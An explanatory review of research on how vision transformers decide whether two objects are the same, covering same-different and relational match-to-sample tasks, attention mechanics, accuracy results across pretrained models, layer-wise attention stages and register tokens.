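# How vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same: the evidence from inside the networks

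## The same-different task and the parts of a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into a grid of small squares, represents each square as a list of numbers, and passes information among those lists through a stack of layers before it outputs an answer about the whole image. Vision transformers classify photographs and match images to captions, but Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) observed in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* that they fail in surprising ways when a task depends on a relation between two things in the image. The most basic of these relations is whether two objects are the same.

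Lepori and colleagues trained several vision transformers to judge whether two objects are the same, then examined the networks' internal activity to see how they did it. Other groups have since studied the related problem of how such a network tracks which squares belong to which object. Presumably it has to do this before it can compare objects, unless each object fits inside one square.

### Why sameness is a relational question

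Most categories have visual features that a network can learn to associate with a label, such as a zebra's stripes. Sameness has no such feature, because it depends on how two objects compare with each other. A picture of two red stars and a picture of two blue squares are both "same", yet they share no colour or outline. A picture of one of those stars beside one of those squares is "different", although each object also appears in a "same" picture.

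Lepori and colleagues call operations like this syntactic, meaning independent of pixel-level features, and contrast them with semantic operations, which rely on image features that correlate with learned labels. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can learn syntactic operations, and the paper traces the dispute to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of connectionism, which models cognition with networks of simple units.

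If the set of objects is small, a network (or a pigeon) could get the right answers by memorising which pairs count as matching, without any grasp of the relation. Researchers therefore put a lot of weight on tests with objects the learner has never seen. *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* treats transfer to new stimuli as a requirement for judging sameness, since only transfer shows that the learner's rule is not tied to the training items.

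### Two tasks, two pictures

In the discrimination task the network sees two objects and must say whether they match in both shape and colour. Picture a white square with an orange cross near the left edge and a brown cross at the lower right. The shapes agree and the colours do not, so the correct answer is "different". Recolour the brown cross orange and the answer becomes "same", wherever on the canvas the two crosses sit. Written out, the rule is

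$$\text{same} \iff \text{shape}_1 = \text{shape}_2 \ \text{ and } \ \text{colour}_1 = \text{colour}_2 .$$

The second task, relational match-to-sample (RMTS), goes back to the psychologist David Premack and requires judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. In the version that Lepori and colleagues built, a "display" pair always occupies the top left corner and a "sample" pair sits somewhere else. If the display pair is two green triangles and the sample pair is two purple circles, both pairs show the relation "same", so the correct answer is "same". Replacing one purple circle with a yellow star makes the sample pair "different", so the answer becomes "different". If a red hexagon then replaces one green triangle, both pairs are "different" and the answer returns to "same", even though no two of the four objects are alike.

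If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the verdicts on the two pairs, the answer is "same" exactly when $s_1 = s_2$. Reversing just one verdict therefore reverses the answer, which is useful when researchers change the verdicts inside a network.

Lepori and colleagues hold that solving RMTS requires forming explicit representations of "same" and "different" and then operating on them, whereas discrimination requires only a single comparison. This is a plausible account of a sensible way to do the task, but a trained network might reach high accuracy by another route. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the network has a separate representation of "same".

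### Which animals and children manage them

Many animals can make simple sameness judgements. Lepori and colleagues mention bees, ducklings and primates. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that learned to give one response when two colour photographs matched and another when they differed, and then applied the rule to new photographs.

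RMTS is much harder. Zhu, Hochmann and colleagues report in *Representations of Entropy and of the Relations Same and Different* that animals typically fail when each set contains two items, while species from pigeons to primates succeed when each set contains sixteen. Training on the large sets does not carry over to the small ones, and animal researchers have concluded that animals succeed with sixteen items by responding to the overall variability of the array, without a concept of sameness. One exception to the general failure comes from Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), who reported the first evidence of relational matching in a New World monkey in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*.

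Studies disagree about the age at which children pass, and Gentner and co-authors call the published results inconsistent. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues, in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, found that three- and four-year-olds fail the two-item version. Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, reports that five-year-olds and some four-year-olds pass, while Lepori and colleagues put the threshold at about six. Much younger children can do an easier, related task. Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, showed Korean toddlers of 18 to 30 months a toy that played music only when the experimenter placed a matching pair of blocks on it. Offered two new pairs, 28 of 41 toddlers chose the matching one. When the toy had played for mismatched pairs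 instead, 25 of 50 chose correctly, which is chance.

Failing the task does not necessarily mean being incapable of it. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample (RMTS)*, review evidence that only humans over five pass spontaneously, but also training studies that rule out a capacity limit in crows, parrots and four-year-olds. Those training studies are the fairer comparison for a neural network, because the networks of Lepori and colleagues went through 6,400 labelled images 200 times, while the children in Zhu's first experiment had eight practice trials with feedback.

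### Two questions inside "object identity"

"Object identity" can refer to two different questions. In a photograph of two zebras that look exactly alike, one question is whether a particular head and leg belong to the same animal, and the other is whether the two animals look the same. These questions have different answers, because the first zebra's head resembles the second zebra's head far more than it resembles its own leg.

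The first question is about instances, meaning individual objects in one image. Object binding is representing which parts or features belong to the same instance. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) studies it under the name *IsSameObject*, which can mislead readers who know the discrimination task. Patches from two identical cars do *not* count as the same object under *IsSameObject*, even though the cars would be labelled "same" in the discrimination task. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats pixel-identical copies of a zebra as separate instances.

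Binding comes in more than one form. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding information in terms of features. If a scene contains something blue and something circular, binding information is the further fact that the circle is the blue thing. A related form of binding is representing which patches belong together, which a network could do without binding features in this sense.

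To judge correctly that two objects are identical, a network has to represent them as two separate objects and also compute that they are the same. Evidence that it represents them separately doesn't show that it computes their sameness.

### From patches to an answer

A typical base-size vision transformer takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, giving a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch's token. In the images used by Lepori and colleagues, each object covers four patches, so at first no single token represents the whole object.

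The tokens also need position information. Most models add to each token a vector that depends on where its patch lies, while some newer ones introduce position during the attention step. Li and colleagues show that without position information, two identical patches would end up with identical features, because they would interact with the other tokens in the same way. The network could not then distinguish between two identical red stars.

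One extra token, the CLS token (for "classification"), corresponds to no patch. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, by Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, says this token summarizes the entire image because it is trained on an image-level objective. In the usual design, a small classifier takes the CLS token after the last layer as input and outputs the answer, here "same" or "different".

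Between the patches and the answer lie twelve layers, each with an attention step and an MLP step. MLP is short for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes every token separately with the same weights. Neither step overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what is already there:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{attention}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{MLP}(x_i).$$

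The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream of token $i$. Both steps work on a normalised copy of it, though this matters little here. The attention step takes all the tokens as input, while the MLP step takes only one, so attention is the only way for information to pass from token to token, as Li and colleagues point out.

If two objects lie in different patches, at least one attention head must move information about one object to the tokens of the other, or information about both to a third token, such as the CLS token or that of a background patch. An MLP may well do part of the comparison, but only after attention has brought information about both objects into the same token.

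### What an attention head computes

Each attention step in a base-size model runs twelve heads side by side. In the notation of Sabri and colleagues, a head takes the normalised vector $h_i$ of each token and multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i .$$

It then scores every pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and turns the scores into weights:

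$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in these models. The exponentials and the division (together, the softmax) make the weights for each reading token $i$ positive, with a sum of 1. The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. Another matrix maps this output back to 768 numbers, and the head adds the result to the residual stream.

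For example, suppose an image has only four patches, the first two on object A and the last two on object B, and the scaled scores for the first patch are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The softmax converts these to weights of about 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06, so the first patch gives 88 per cent of its attention weight to its own object and 12 per cent to the other. If the scores were reversed, most of the weight would go to object B.

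Queries and keys determine which tokens a token attends to, and values determine what information it takes from them. Sabri and colleagues call these two halves the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit, terms from earlier work on language models. Because the two are separate, a map of the weights $A_{ij}$ can show that the patches of one cross attend heavily to the other cross without showing whether the information transferred was colour, shape or something unrelated to the task.

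One can also write the score as $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, which shows that every head contains a learned comparison between two tokens. A high score means that token $i$ takes in a lot of information from token $j$, not that the two are the same. A head can learn to give high scores to tokens that match, to tokens that contrast, or to whatever lies to the left.

### The pretrained networks

To train a vision transformer on same-different pictures, researchers usually start with a network already trained on a large collection of images. Five such networks recur in this literature, and Lepori and colleagues list how many images each was trained on.

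| Network | What it learned to do | Images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match an image with its text caption | 400 million |
| DINO | Give matching outputs, without labels, for altered views of one image, with a "teacher" copy of the network as the guide | 1.28 million |
| DINOv2 | The successor to DINO, also without labels, on far more data | 142 million |
| MAE (masked autoencoder) | Reconstruct patches missing from the input | 1.28 million |
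| Supervised ImageNet | Name the category of a labelled photograph | 14.2 million |

The models differ as widely in the amount of training data as in the training signal, so comparing CLIP with MAE, for example, does not by itself show whether the amount of data or the signal is responsible.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train such a network on a new task, usually in small steps so that it keeps most of what it has already learned. Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned all five on discrimination and on RMTS, and for comparison trained a network that started from random weights. Li and colleagues, and Sabri and colleagues, left the weights frozen and studied what the networks already do with ordinary photographs. A result about binding in a frozen DINOv2 may therefore not hold in a CLIP model after 200 rounds of training on coloured shapes, and needs to be tested there.

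### Observing, decoding and intervening

The main reason to look inside a network is that very different procedures can produce the same answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained network carries out. Its most ambitious product is a circuit, which *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) defines as a connected subgraph of attention and MLP operations. In other words, a circuit is a set of specific components, and the links between them, that together perform a task. The standard example comes from language models, where two attention heads in sequence continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the two heads make the model more likely to predict B.

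In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori and colleagues describe two stages of processing, spread over groups of layers, and leave identifying the exact heads and MLPs to future work.

The methods differ in how much they can establish. Observing means recording what the network does, for instance by plotting attention weights. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cautions against reading such plots as explanations, because attention weights do not always correspond to the model's behaviour. Decoding goes further. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from the activations, such as whether two patches lie on the same object. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

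To show that a network uses a head or the information in a token's vector, researchers have to intervene. They remove the head's contribution, or overwrite part of the vector, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that observe correlations and manipulations that establish which heads drive behaviour. Even a successful intervention supports only the claim it tested. For example, if editing a component changes where a head attends, this shows that the component controls the head's attention, but the final answer may not change.

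These studies number layers differently. Lepori and colleagues count from 0, so their twelve layers run from 0 to 11. Sabri and colleagues count layers from 1 (and heads from 0), so a head in "layer 10" of *Objects as Addresses* is in the block that Lepori and colleagues would call layer 9. Li and colleagues compare networks of different depths, so they give the layer where binding is easiest to decode as a fraction of the network's depth.

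## What accuracy tests show

For years, researchers studied sameness in neural networks mostly by training a network on labelled pictures and counting its correct answers on new ones. In 2021, a plain vision transformer could not learn even the simplest same-different puzzle, but by 2023 a pretrained one made almost no mistakes on shapes of the same kind.

### From SVRT to the first transformers

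In 2011 François Fleuret and colleagues published the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 puzzles made of simple closed outlines. The solver must work out each puzzle's hidden rule from images that obey it and images that break it. *Recurrent Vision Transformer for Solving Visual Reasoning Problems* (Messina, Amato and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on four puzzles that require comparing shapes. In Problem 1 the two shapes are identical apart from their position. Problem 5 has two pairs of identical shapes, Problem 20 has a shape and its mirror image, and Problem 21 has a shape and a rotated, rescaled copy.

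In 2018 Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre reported that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers before transformers, had difficulty with same-different problems. These networks slide small learned filters across the image, so only their deeper layers can relate distant regions. Later work found that networks trained from scratch tended to memorise the training examples. Deeper networks did better. In the comparison by Messina and colleagues, an 18-layer network trained on 28,000 images scored 99.2 per cent on Problem 1 but only 50.0 per cent, or chance, on Problem 21.

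Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers showed in 2022 that a high score on one kind of shape may not carry over to others. They built versions of the same-different task with arrows, irregular polygons and randomly coloured figures. Networks that did well on shapes like those in their training data did much worse on the other kinds.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, have since traced much of this failure to the training method. They trained small convolutional networks on ten versions of the task at once, and ordinary training left most scores near 50 per cent. They then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt to any one version after brief practice on a few labelled examples. Ordinary training minimises the summed error $\sum_t L_t(\theta)$ over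 the versions $t$. Meta-learning instead minimises

$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)\big),$$

the error that remains after one practice step of size $\alpha$. A six-layer network trained this way was almost perfect on all ten versions. When Gupta and colleagues left one version out of training, the network still reached about 95 per cent on it in seven cases out of ten. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) also points to training. On a variant of SVRT with random bit patterns, networks that reshaped their internal features more during training needed fewer training patterns before they generalised to new ones.

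At first, transformers did no better than the early convolutional networks. Messina and colleagues trained a plain vision transformer from scratch on each of their four puzzles, and it scored 50.0 per cent on every one, whether it had 28,000 training images or 400,000. Their own model has a small convolutional network followed by a single transformer layer that is applied repeatedly. Its smaller version scored between 95.7 and 99.9 per cent with 400,000 training images, and it has 0.9 million weights compared with the plain transformer's 26 million. The plain transformer can in principle compare any two patches in its first layer, so it probably failed because it did not learn to make the right comparisons.

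### What pretraining changed

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) gave the strongest evidence for that reading in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They built four sets of same-different images, one each for SVRT-style squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of everyday objects. No test object appeared in training. A base-size vision transformer trained from random weights stayed at chance on squiggles, even though its training error fell to zero. After CLIP pretraining, the same architecture scored close to 100 per cent on all four sets.

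They also tested each fine-tuned CLIP model on the kinds of object it had not been fine-tuned on. The figures are median percentage accuracies over five training runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

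Networks trained on squiggles generalised to everything else tested, but networks trained on coloured shapes did not generalise to squiggles at all. A likely reason is that squiggles have no colour or texture, so the network has to learn to compare outlines. However, one of the five squiggle-trained runs generalised much less well than the others.

Further tests showed that the relation the model learned was not exact equality. When Tartaglini and colleagues made "different" pairs by mirroring one object, the squiggle-trained model's accuracy on photographs fell from 96.7 to 51.8 per cent, because it called nearly every pair "same". Pretraining may explain this, since it often includes flipped copies of the same image.

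The model also answered "same" to nearly every image in four of Puebla and Bowers's harder sets, where the two objects look very alike. But on three of the four, its internal score for "same" was higher on average when the objects matched. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the model measures how similar two objects are and applies a threshold that suits squiggles. If so, a network can score at chance while carrying some information about whether the objects match.

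### Results from 2025 and 2026

Vision transformers fine-tuned on images of two clearly separated objects can now judge whether the objects are the same with high accuracy. Recent behavioural work has mostly moved to vision-language models, which feed an image network's output into a language model and are given the task as a prompt, without being fine-tuned on it.

These models did poorly in early tests. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SVRT puzzles, giving them between one and nine labelled examples of each puzzle. All five did worse than people, and four were at chance on puzzles with six objects. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) showed models an object made of several shapes and asked whether the same object, possibly moved or rotated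 as a whole, appeared in a second image. In the standard version, none of the models, which included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly better than guessing, while the human tester made no mistakes.

By October 2026, the best models had achieved perfect scores on one relational test. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) presented models with two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and a made-up name for it. The models then chose which of two further images the name applied to. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects but broke the pattern. Answering without written reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image with the same pattern every time. GPT-5.4-mini chose it in 32 per cent of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 42.5 per cent.

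This test measures preference, since neither choice is strictly wrong. It differs from the RMTS task of Lepori and colleagues, where a single image holds both pairs. How often models choose the relational match also depends on the relation. When the samples shared only the number of objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match in 99.0 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 82.5 per cent.

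### The images Lepori and colleagues used

Lepori and colleagues designed their images so that they could examine a network's internal activity as well as its answers. They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours to get 256 objects. Each colour covers a range of values. A red pixel's red value, for instance, is drawn from a bell curve centred on 233 with a spread of 10, and its green and blue values vary around 30 and 90. The pixels are drawn afresh for every image, so two red stars never match pixel for pixel, and a network cannot solve the task by comparing one pixel from each object.

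The objects appear on a white background. For networks with 16-pixel patches, each object measures about 28 by 28 pixels, slightly smaller than the four patches that contain it, and its position within them varies at random. The training, validation and test sets each contain 6,400 images, half labeled "same" and half "different".

Keeping each object inside whole patches makes the later analysis much easier, because researchers know which four tokens began as each object. They can then add up the attention from one object to the other, or copy one object's vectors into a run on another image. These methods come from work on language models, where each token is usually a meaningful unit such as a word. In ordinary photographs, however, objects cross patch borders, so many patches contain parts of two things.

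### Scores by model

The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for networks that Lepori and colleagues trained on all 256 objects. The photorealistic column shows how the networks trained on discrimination did on rendered scenes, without further training.

| Pretraining | Discrimination | Photorealistic discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 99.5 | 48.0 | 98.2 |
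| Supervised ImageNet | 97.5 | 53.0 | 89.3 |
| DINO | 95.6 | 50.9 | 87.7 |
| MAE | 98.0 | 52.4 | 93.4 |
| None (from scratch) | 80.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

All the pretrained networks do well on discrimination, but their accuracy differs more on RMTS. On discrimination, the network trained from scratch reached 95.9 per cent on its training images but only 80.5 per cent on new ones, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training images. On RMTS, it did no better than chance even on the training images.

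The photorealistic test contains 1,024 images of objects on a table, rendered from 16 3D models. The objects are turned at random, stand at different distances from the camera and sometimes partly hide each other, so matching objects can look different. Only CLIP still performs well on these images. DINOv2's accuracy drops to chance, although its attention still moves from within objects to between them. The test has equal numbers of "same" and "different" images, so a network that gave one answer every time would also score 50 per cent. DINOv2 may therefore fail to compare the objects, or it may compare them but apply a threshold for "same" that no longer suits the images.

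The ordinary test images are a weak check on memorisation, because they use the same 256 objects as the training images. Only 256 matching pairs are possible, so the 3,200 training images that show a match must repeat many pairs in new positions. Lepori and colleagues therefore also trained networks on only 32 objects, with each shape in two colours, and tested them on combinations of shape and colour that were not in the training images.

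| Pretraining | Discrimination, seen combinations | Discrimination, unseen combinations | RMTS, seen combinations | RMTS, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| Supervised ImageNet | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 92.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| None (from scratch) | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

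New combinations barely lower the networks' accuracy on discrimination. On RMTS, they lower accuracy by eight to ten points for the ImageNet and DINO networks and not at all for CLIP. Small differences deserve little weight, though, because DINO scored 94.7 per cent on RMTS after training on 32 objects and only 87.7 per cent after training on 256, and there is no obvious reason why less variety should help.

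A harder test uses objects whose shapes and colours are both new. A CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, in which each object fits inside one patch, was trained on all 256 objects and then scored 95.8 per cent on new objects in discrimination and 90.5 per cent in RMTS. After training on 32 objects, it scored 98.0 and 86.2 per cent. The model cannot have relied only on a stored list of matching pairs, because the list would not have included the new objects.

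### How different algorithms reach the same score

Ruling out a stored list still leaves many possible procedures. Suppose a network ignored shape and answered "same" whenever the two colours matched. It would get every matching pair right. It would go wrong only on mismatched pairs that happen to share a colour, and for any given object that is true of 15 of its 255 possible partners. If the mismatched pairs are an even sample of all the possible ones, the network's accuracy on discrimination would be

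$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{15}{255}\right) \approx 0.97 .$$

A network that compared only shapes would do as well as one that compared only colours. On RMTS, either rule would give about 94 per cent. CLIP and DINOv2 beat these figures on both tasks, so they probably use both properties, but on discrimination they do so by only about two points. The ImageNet, DINO and MAE networks score between 95.6 and 98.0 per cent, close to what colour alone would give. Testing on new combinations of shape and colour would not reveal the shortcut either, because a rule about colour works just as well on a new shape.

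Tartaglini and colleagues found that models with the same score on a standard test can still judge sameness differently. They fine-tuned CLIP models on coloured shapes, on grey versions that kept the texture, or on plain grey silhouettes. All three models scored 100 per cent on the standard test, rounded to the nearest point. The researchers then tested the models on pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. The model trained on coloured shapes called 89 per cent of these pairs "same", the one trained on grey textures 59 per cent, and the one trained on silhouettes 2 per cent. The standard test did not reveal this difference because its mismatched objects differed in shape, colour and texture at once.

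Researchers can rule out a shortcut by redesigning the test images, but only once they have thought of that shortcut. In the test by Minegishi and colleagues, the image with the right pattern always contained a single shape and the wrong one mixed several, so a model could have chosen by that cue alone. When they removed the cue and retested six models, no score changed by more than two points. The models probably didn't rely on that cue, then, but the result doesn't establish which procedure they follow. Minegishi and colleagues note that a model could reach a ceiling score through either real abstraction or simpler strategies.

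RMTS has the same difficulty even when a network uses both shape and colour. The network might judge each pair, store the two results and compare them. It might instead count the mismatched pairs in the whole image and answer "different" only when the count is one. Both procedures always give the right answer, but only the first needs a separate record of whether each pair matches.

Lepori and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy can work quite differently inside. MAE scored 98.0 per cent on discrimination and CLIP scored 99.3, but CLIP's attention divides into an early stage within objects and a later stage between them, while MAE's does not.

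## Where attention goes, layer by layer

Lepori and colleagues scored each of a network's 144 heads between 0 and 1 to compare attention across networks. An object's patches attend mostly to that same object in heads that score near 0, called local heads, and mostly to other objects or the empty background in heads that score near 1, called global heads.

### The head score

The calculation starts with one head and one image. For each object, it takes the attention weights that the object's four patches give to patches outside the object, leaves out the CLS token, and averages over the four patches. If $O_k$ is the set of patches that cover object $k$, the share of attention leaving that object is

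$$g_k = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i \in O_k}\ \sum_{\substack{j \notin O_k \\ j \neq \text{CLS}}} A_{ij} .$$

The head's score for the image is the larger of the two shares. If 0.30 of the attention leaves one object and 0.45 leaves the other, the score is 0.45. Lepori and colleagues repeated this for 500 "same" images and 500 "different" ones and averaged the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{\text{images}} \max(g_1, g_2).$$

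Taking the larger share makes heads look slightly more global than they are on average. In the example, the mean share is only 0.375.

The treatment of the CLS token could matter more. The paper excludes attention to it but does not specify whether the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The formula above assumes that they are not. Suppose an object's patches give 60 per cent of their attention to the CLS token, 30 per cent to their own object and 10 per cent to everything else. The share leaving the object is 0.10 without rescaling and 0.25 with it. Without rescaling, a head whose object patches attended only to the CLS token would score 0 and count as local, even though none of them attended to their own object.

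A high score by itself is little evidence that a head compares objects. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 196 patches would give each object about 2 per cent and score 0.98 without comparing anything. A low score is harder to get by accident. If a head always attended one patch to the right, whatever the picture showed, an object's two left-hand patches would attend to the object and its two right-hand patches would miss it, so the head would score about 0.5. A score near 0 therefore suggests that the head responds to where the object is, unless each patch is attending to itself.

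### The order of the peaks

A global head might attend to the other object or to nothing relevant, so Lepori and colleagues also split the outgoing attention by destination. For each layer, they plotted the largest share of attention that any single head gives to the same object, to the object it is compared with, to the other pair (in RMTS) and to the background. A peak at layer 6 therefore describes only the head with the largest share in that layer, and the other eleven heads may behave differently.

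In the CLIP network fine-tuned on discrimination, the attention heads are mostly local in the early layers, then switch abruptly to mostly global at layer 6. Within-object attention is strong through the first six layers and peaks at layer 3. Within-pair attention climbs over the same layers and peaks at layer 6. Attention to the background starts to grow around layer 4 and peaks at layer 10. After layer 6, it accounts for nearly all the attention leaving the objects. Lepori and colleagues call the earlier layers the perceptual stage and the later ones the relational stage.

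The CLIP network fine-tuned on RMTS, which requires one more comparison, also has one more attention peak. Within-object attention peaks at layer 3 and within-pair attention at layer 5, followed by between-pair attention and then background attention. A person working through the task deliberately might follow the same order, looking at the objects, judging each pair, and then comparing the two judgments.

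The other networks follow this order less closely or not at all.

| Pretraining | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Within-object at 3, within-pair at 6, background at 10 | Within-object at 3, within-pair at 5, then between-pair, then background |
| DINOv2 | Within-object at 3, then within-pair, then background | Within-object at 3, within-pair at 8, between-pair at 11, background fairly high throughout |
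| Supervised ImageNet | Two stages, loosely | Two stages, loosely |
| DINO | Local and global mixed throughout | Local and global mixed throughout |
| MAE | Local and global mixed throughout | Local and global mixed throughout |
| None (from scratch) | No clear shift from local to global | – |

The DINOv2 entries exclude layer 0, where every kind of attention spikes at once. The spikes must come from different heads, because one head's shares cannot add up to more than 1. Lepori and colleagues suspect the spikes are an artefact of image size. DINOv2 learned its position vectors on images 518 pixels wide, and fitting them to 224-pixel images requires interpolation, which might disturb the first layer.

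DINOv2's between-pair peak on RMTS is also odd because it falls in the final layer. If the classifier takes only the CLS token as input, as is usual, nothing the object tokens pick up in this layer can reach the answer, because no later attention step can pass it to the CLS token. Any between-pair attention that helps must then come from earlier layers.

In the CLIP network with 32-pixel patches, within-object attention peaks at layer 3 on both tasks, and within-pair attention peaks at layer 6 on discrimination and layer 5 on RMTS. These are the same layers as in the 16-pixel network, though within-object attention stays high for longer. Each object fits inside one 32-pixel patch, so within-object attention here is a patch attending to itself, and there are no parts to join. The early stage therefore can't consist only of assembling objects from pieces. It may also be where the network computes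 an object's properties, or where heads that will later compare objects don't yet have anything to compare.

### Four example heads

To illustrate the stages, Lepori and colleagues picked four heads at random from different depths of the CLIP network and plotted their attention on one discrimination image.

In layer 1, head 5 links the patches of each object from left to right. Other heads in that layer do the same from right to left or from top to bottom, and Lepori and colleagues interpret them as making low-level comparisons that help form a representation of the object. In layer 5, head 9 links every patch of an object to all the patches of the same object. In layer 6, the patches of each object attend to the other object in head 11, which is consistent with comparing the two. Head 6 in layer 10 is harder to interpret. Lepori and colleagues suggest that by then the network is using object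 and background tokens to store information, possibly its decision. Four heads from the network trained from scratch show no such interpretable patterns.

These examples make the averages easier to picture, but they are four heads out of 144 on one image. The plots also include only the eight object tokens, so the one for the layer 10 head omits the background, which receives nearly all the outgoing attention at that depth. Lepori and colleagues also write that by layer 5 the four tokens of an object have moved close together in the network's internal space. That may be true, but attention can't show it, because tokens can attend to one another while their vectors stay far apart.

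### Why objects attend to an empty background

In the later layers, the objects' patches attend heavily to the background, and it is not obvious why, since the background in these images is plain white. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the processing may have moved into register tokens, a term from *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023).

Darcet and colleagues noticed that in many large vision transformers, a few patch tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2 per cent of tokens are this long, and most of them are in uniform areas, where a patch resembles its neighbours. A simple classifier identified the position of an ordinary token 41.7 per cent of the time, but the position of a long token only 22.8 per cent of the time. The long tokens were much better for classifying the whole image. On a collection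 of car photographs, a classifier was right 85.2 per cent of the time when given one long token, against 10.8 per cent when given one ordinary token.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches that contribute little to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with a few extra blank tokens, which they called registers, the long patch tokens disappeared. Lepori and colleagues use "register" for background patches that seem to serve the same purpose, and a blank white canvas has many background patches.

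Only some of their networks are likely to contain such tokens. Darcet and colleagues found long tokens in base-size OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. In DINOv2 they found them only from the "large" size upward, and in DINO they found none. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and also found long tokens in base-size OpenCLIP but not in base-size DINOv2, the size Lepori and colleagues used. So the steady background attention in Lepori and colleagues' DINOv2 network probably does not come from long tokens. It could still come from register-like tokens, because Baxevanakis and colleagues also found tokens in a larger DINOv2 that draw a great deal of attention without being unusually long.

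The case is better for CLIP. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the long tokens in base-size OpenCLIP appear after the MLP of layer 6, which is about where background attention takes over in the CLIP network of Lepori and colleagues. They traced the tokens to a small set of neurons and could make long tokens appear wherever they liked by copying those neurons' activity to other positions. Switching the neurons off cut the network's accuracy at naming ImageNet categories by about 20 per cent, so the network depends on them for that task. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a network that judges sameness. Lepori and colleagues changed object tokens, not background ones.

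The direction of the measured attention is also a problem. The measurements cover attention *from* object patches *to* the background, through which object tokens take in information from background tokens. Information about the objects would enter the background through attention in the other direction, which the plotted shares do not include. The measurements are what one would expect if object tokens were retrieving something already stored in the background, but they do not show how it got there.

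Many late heads may instead be idle. Each token's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that isn't useful for an image must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts 95 per cent on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks in vision transformers tend to be uninformative background patches, and adding registers moves the sink without removing it.

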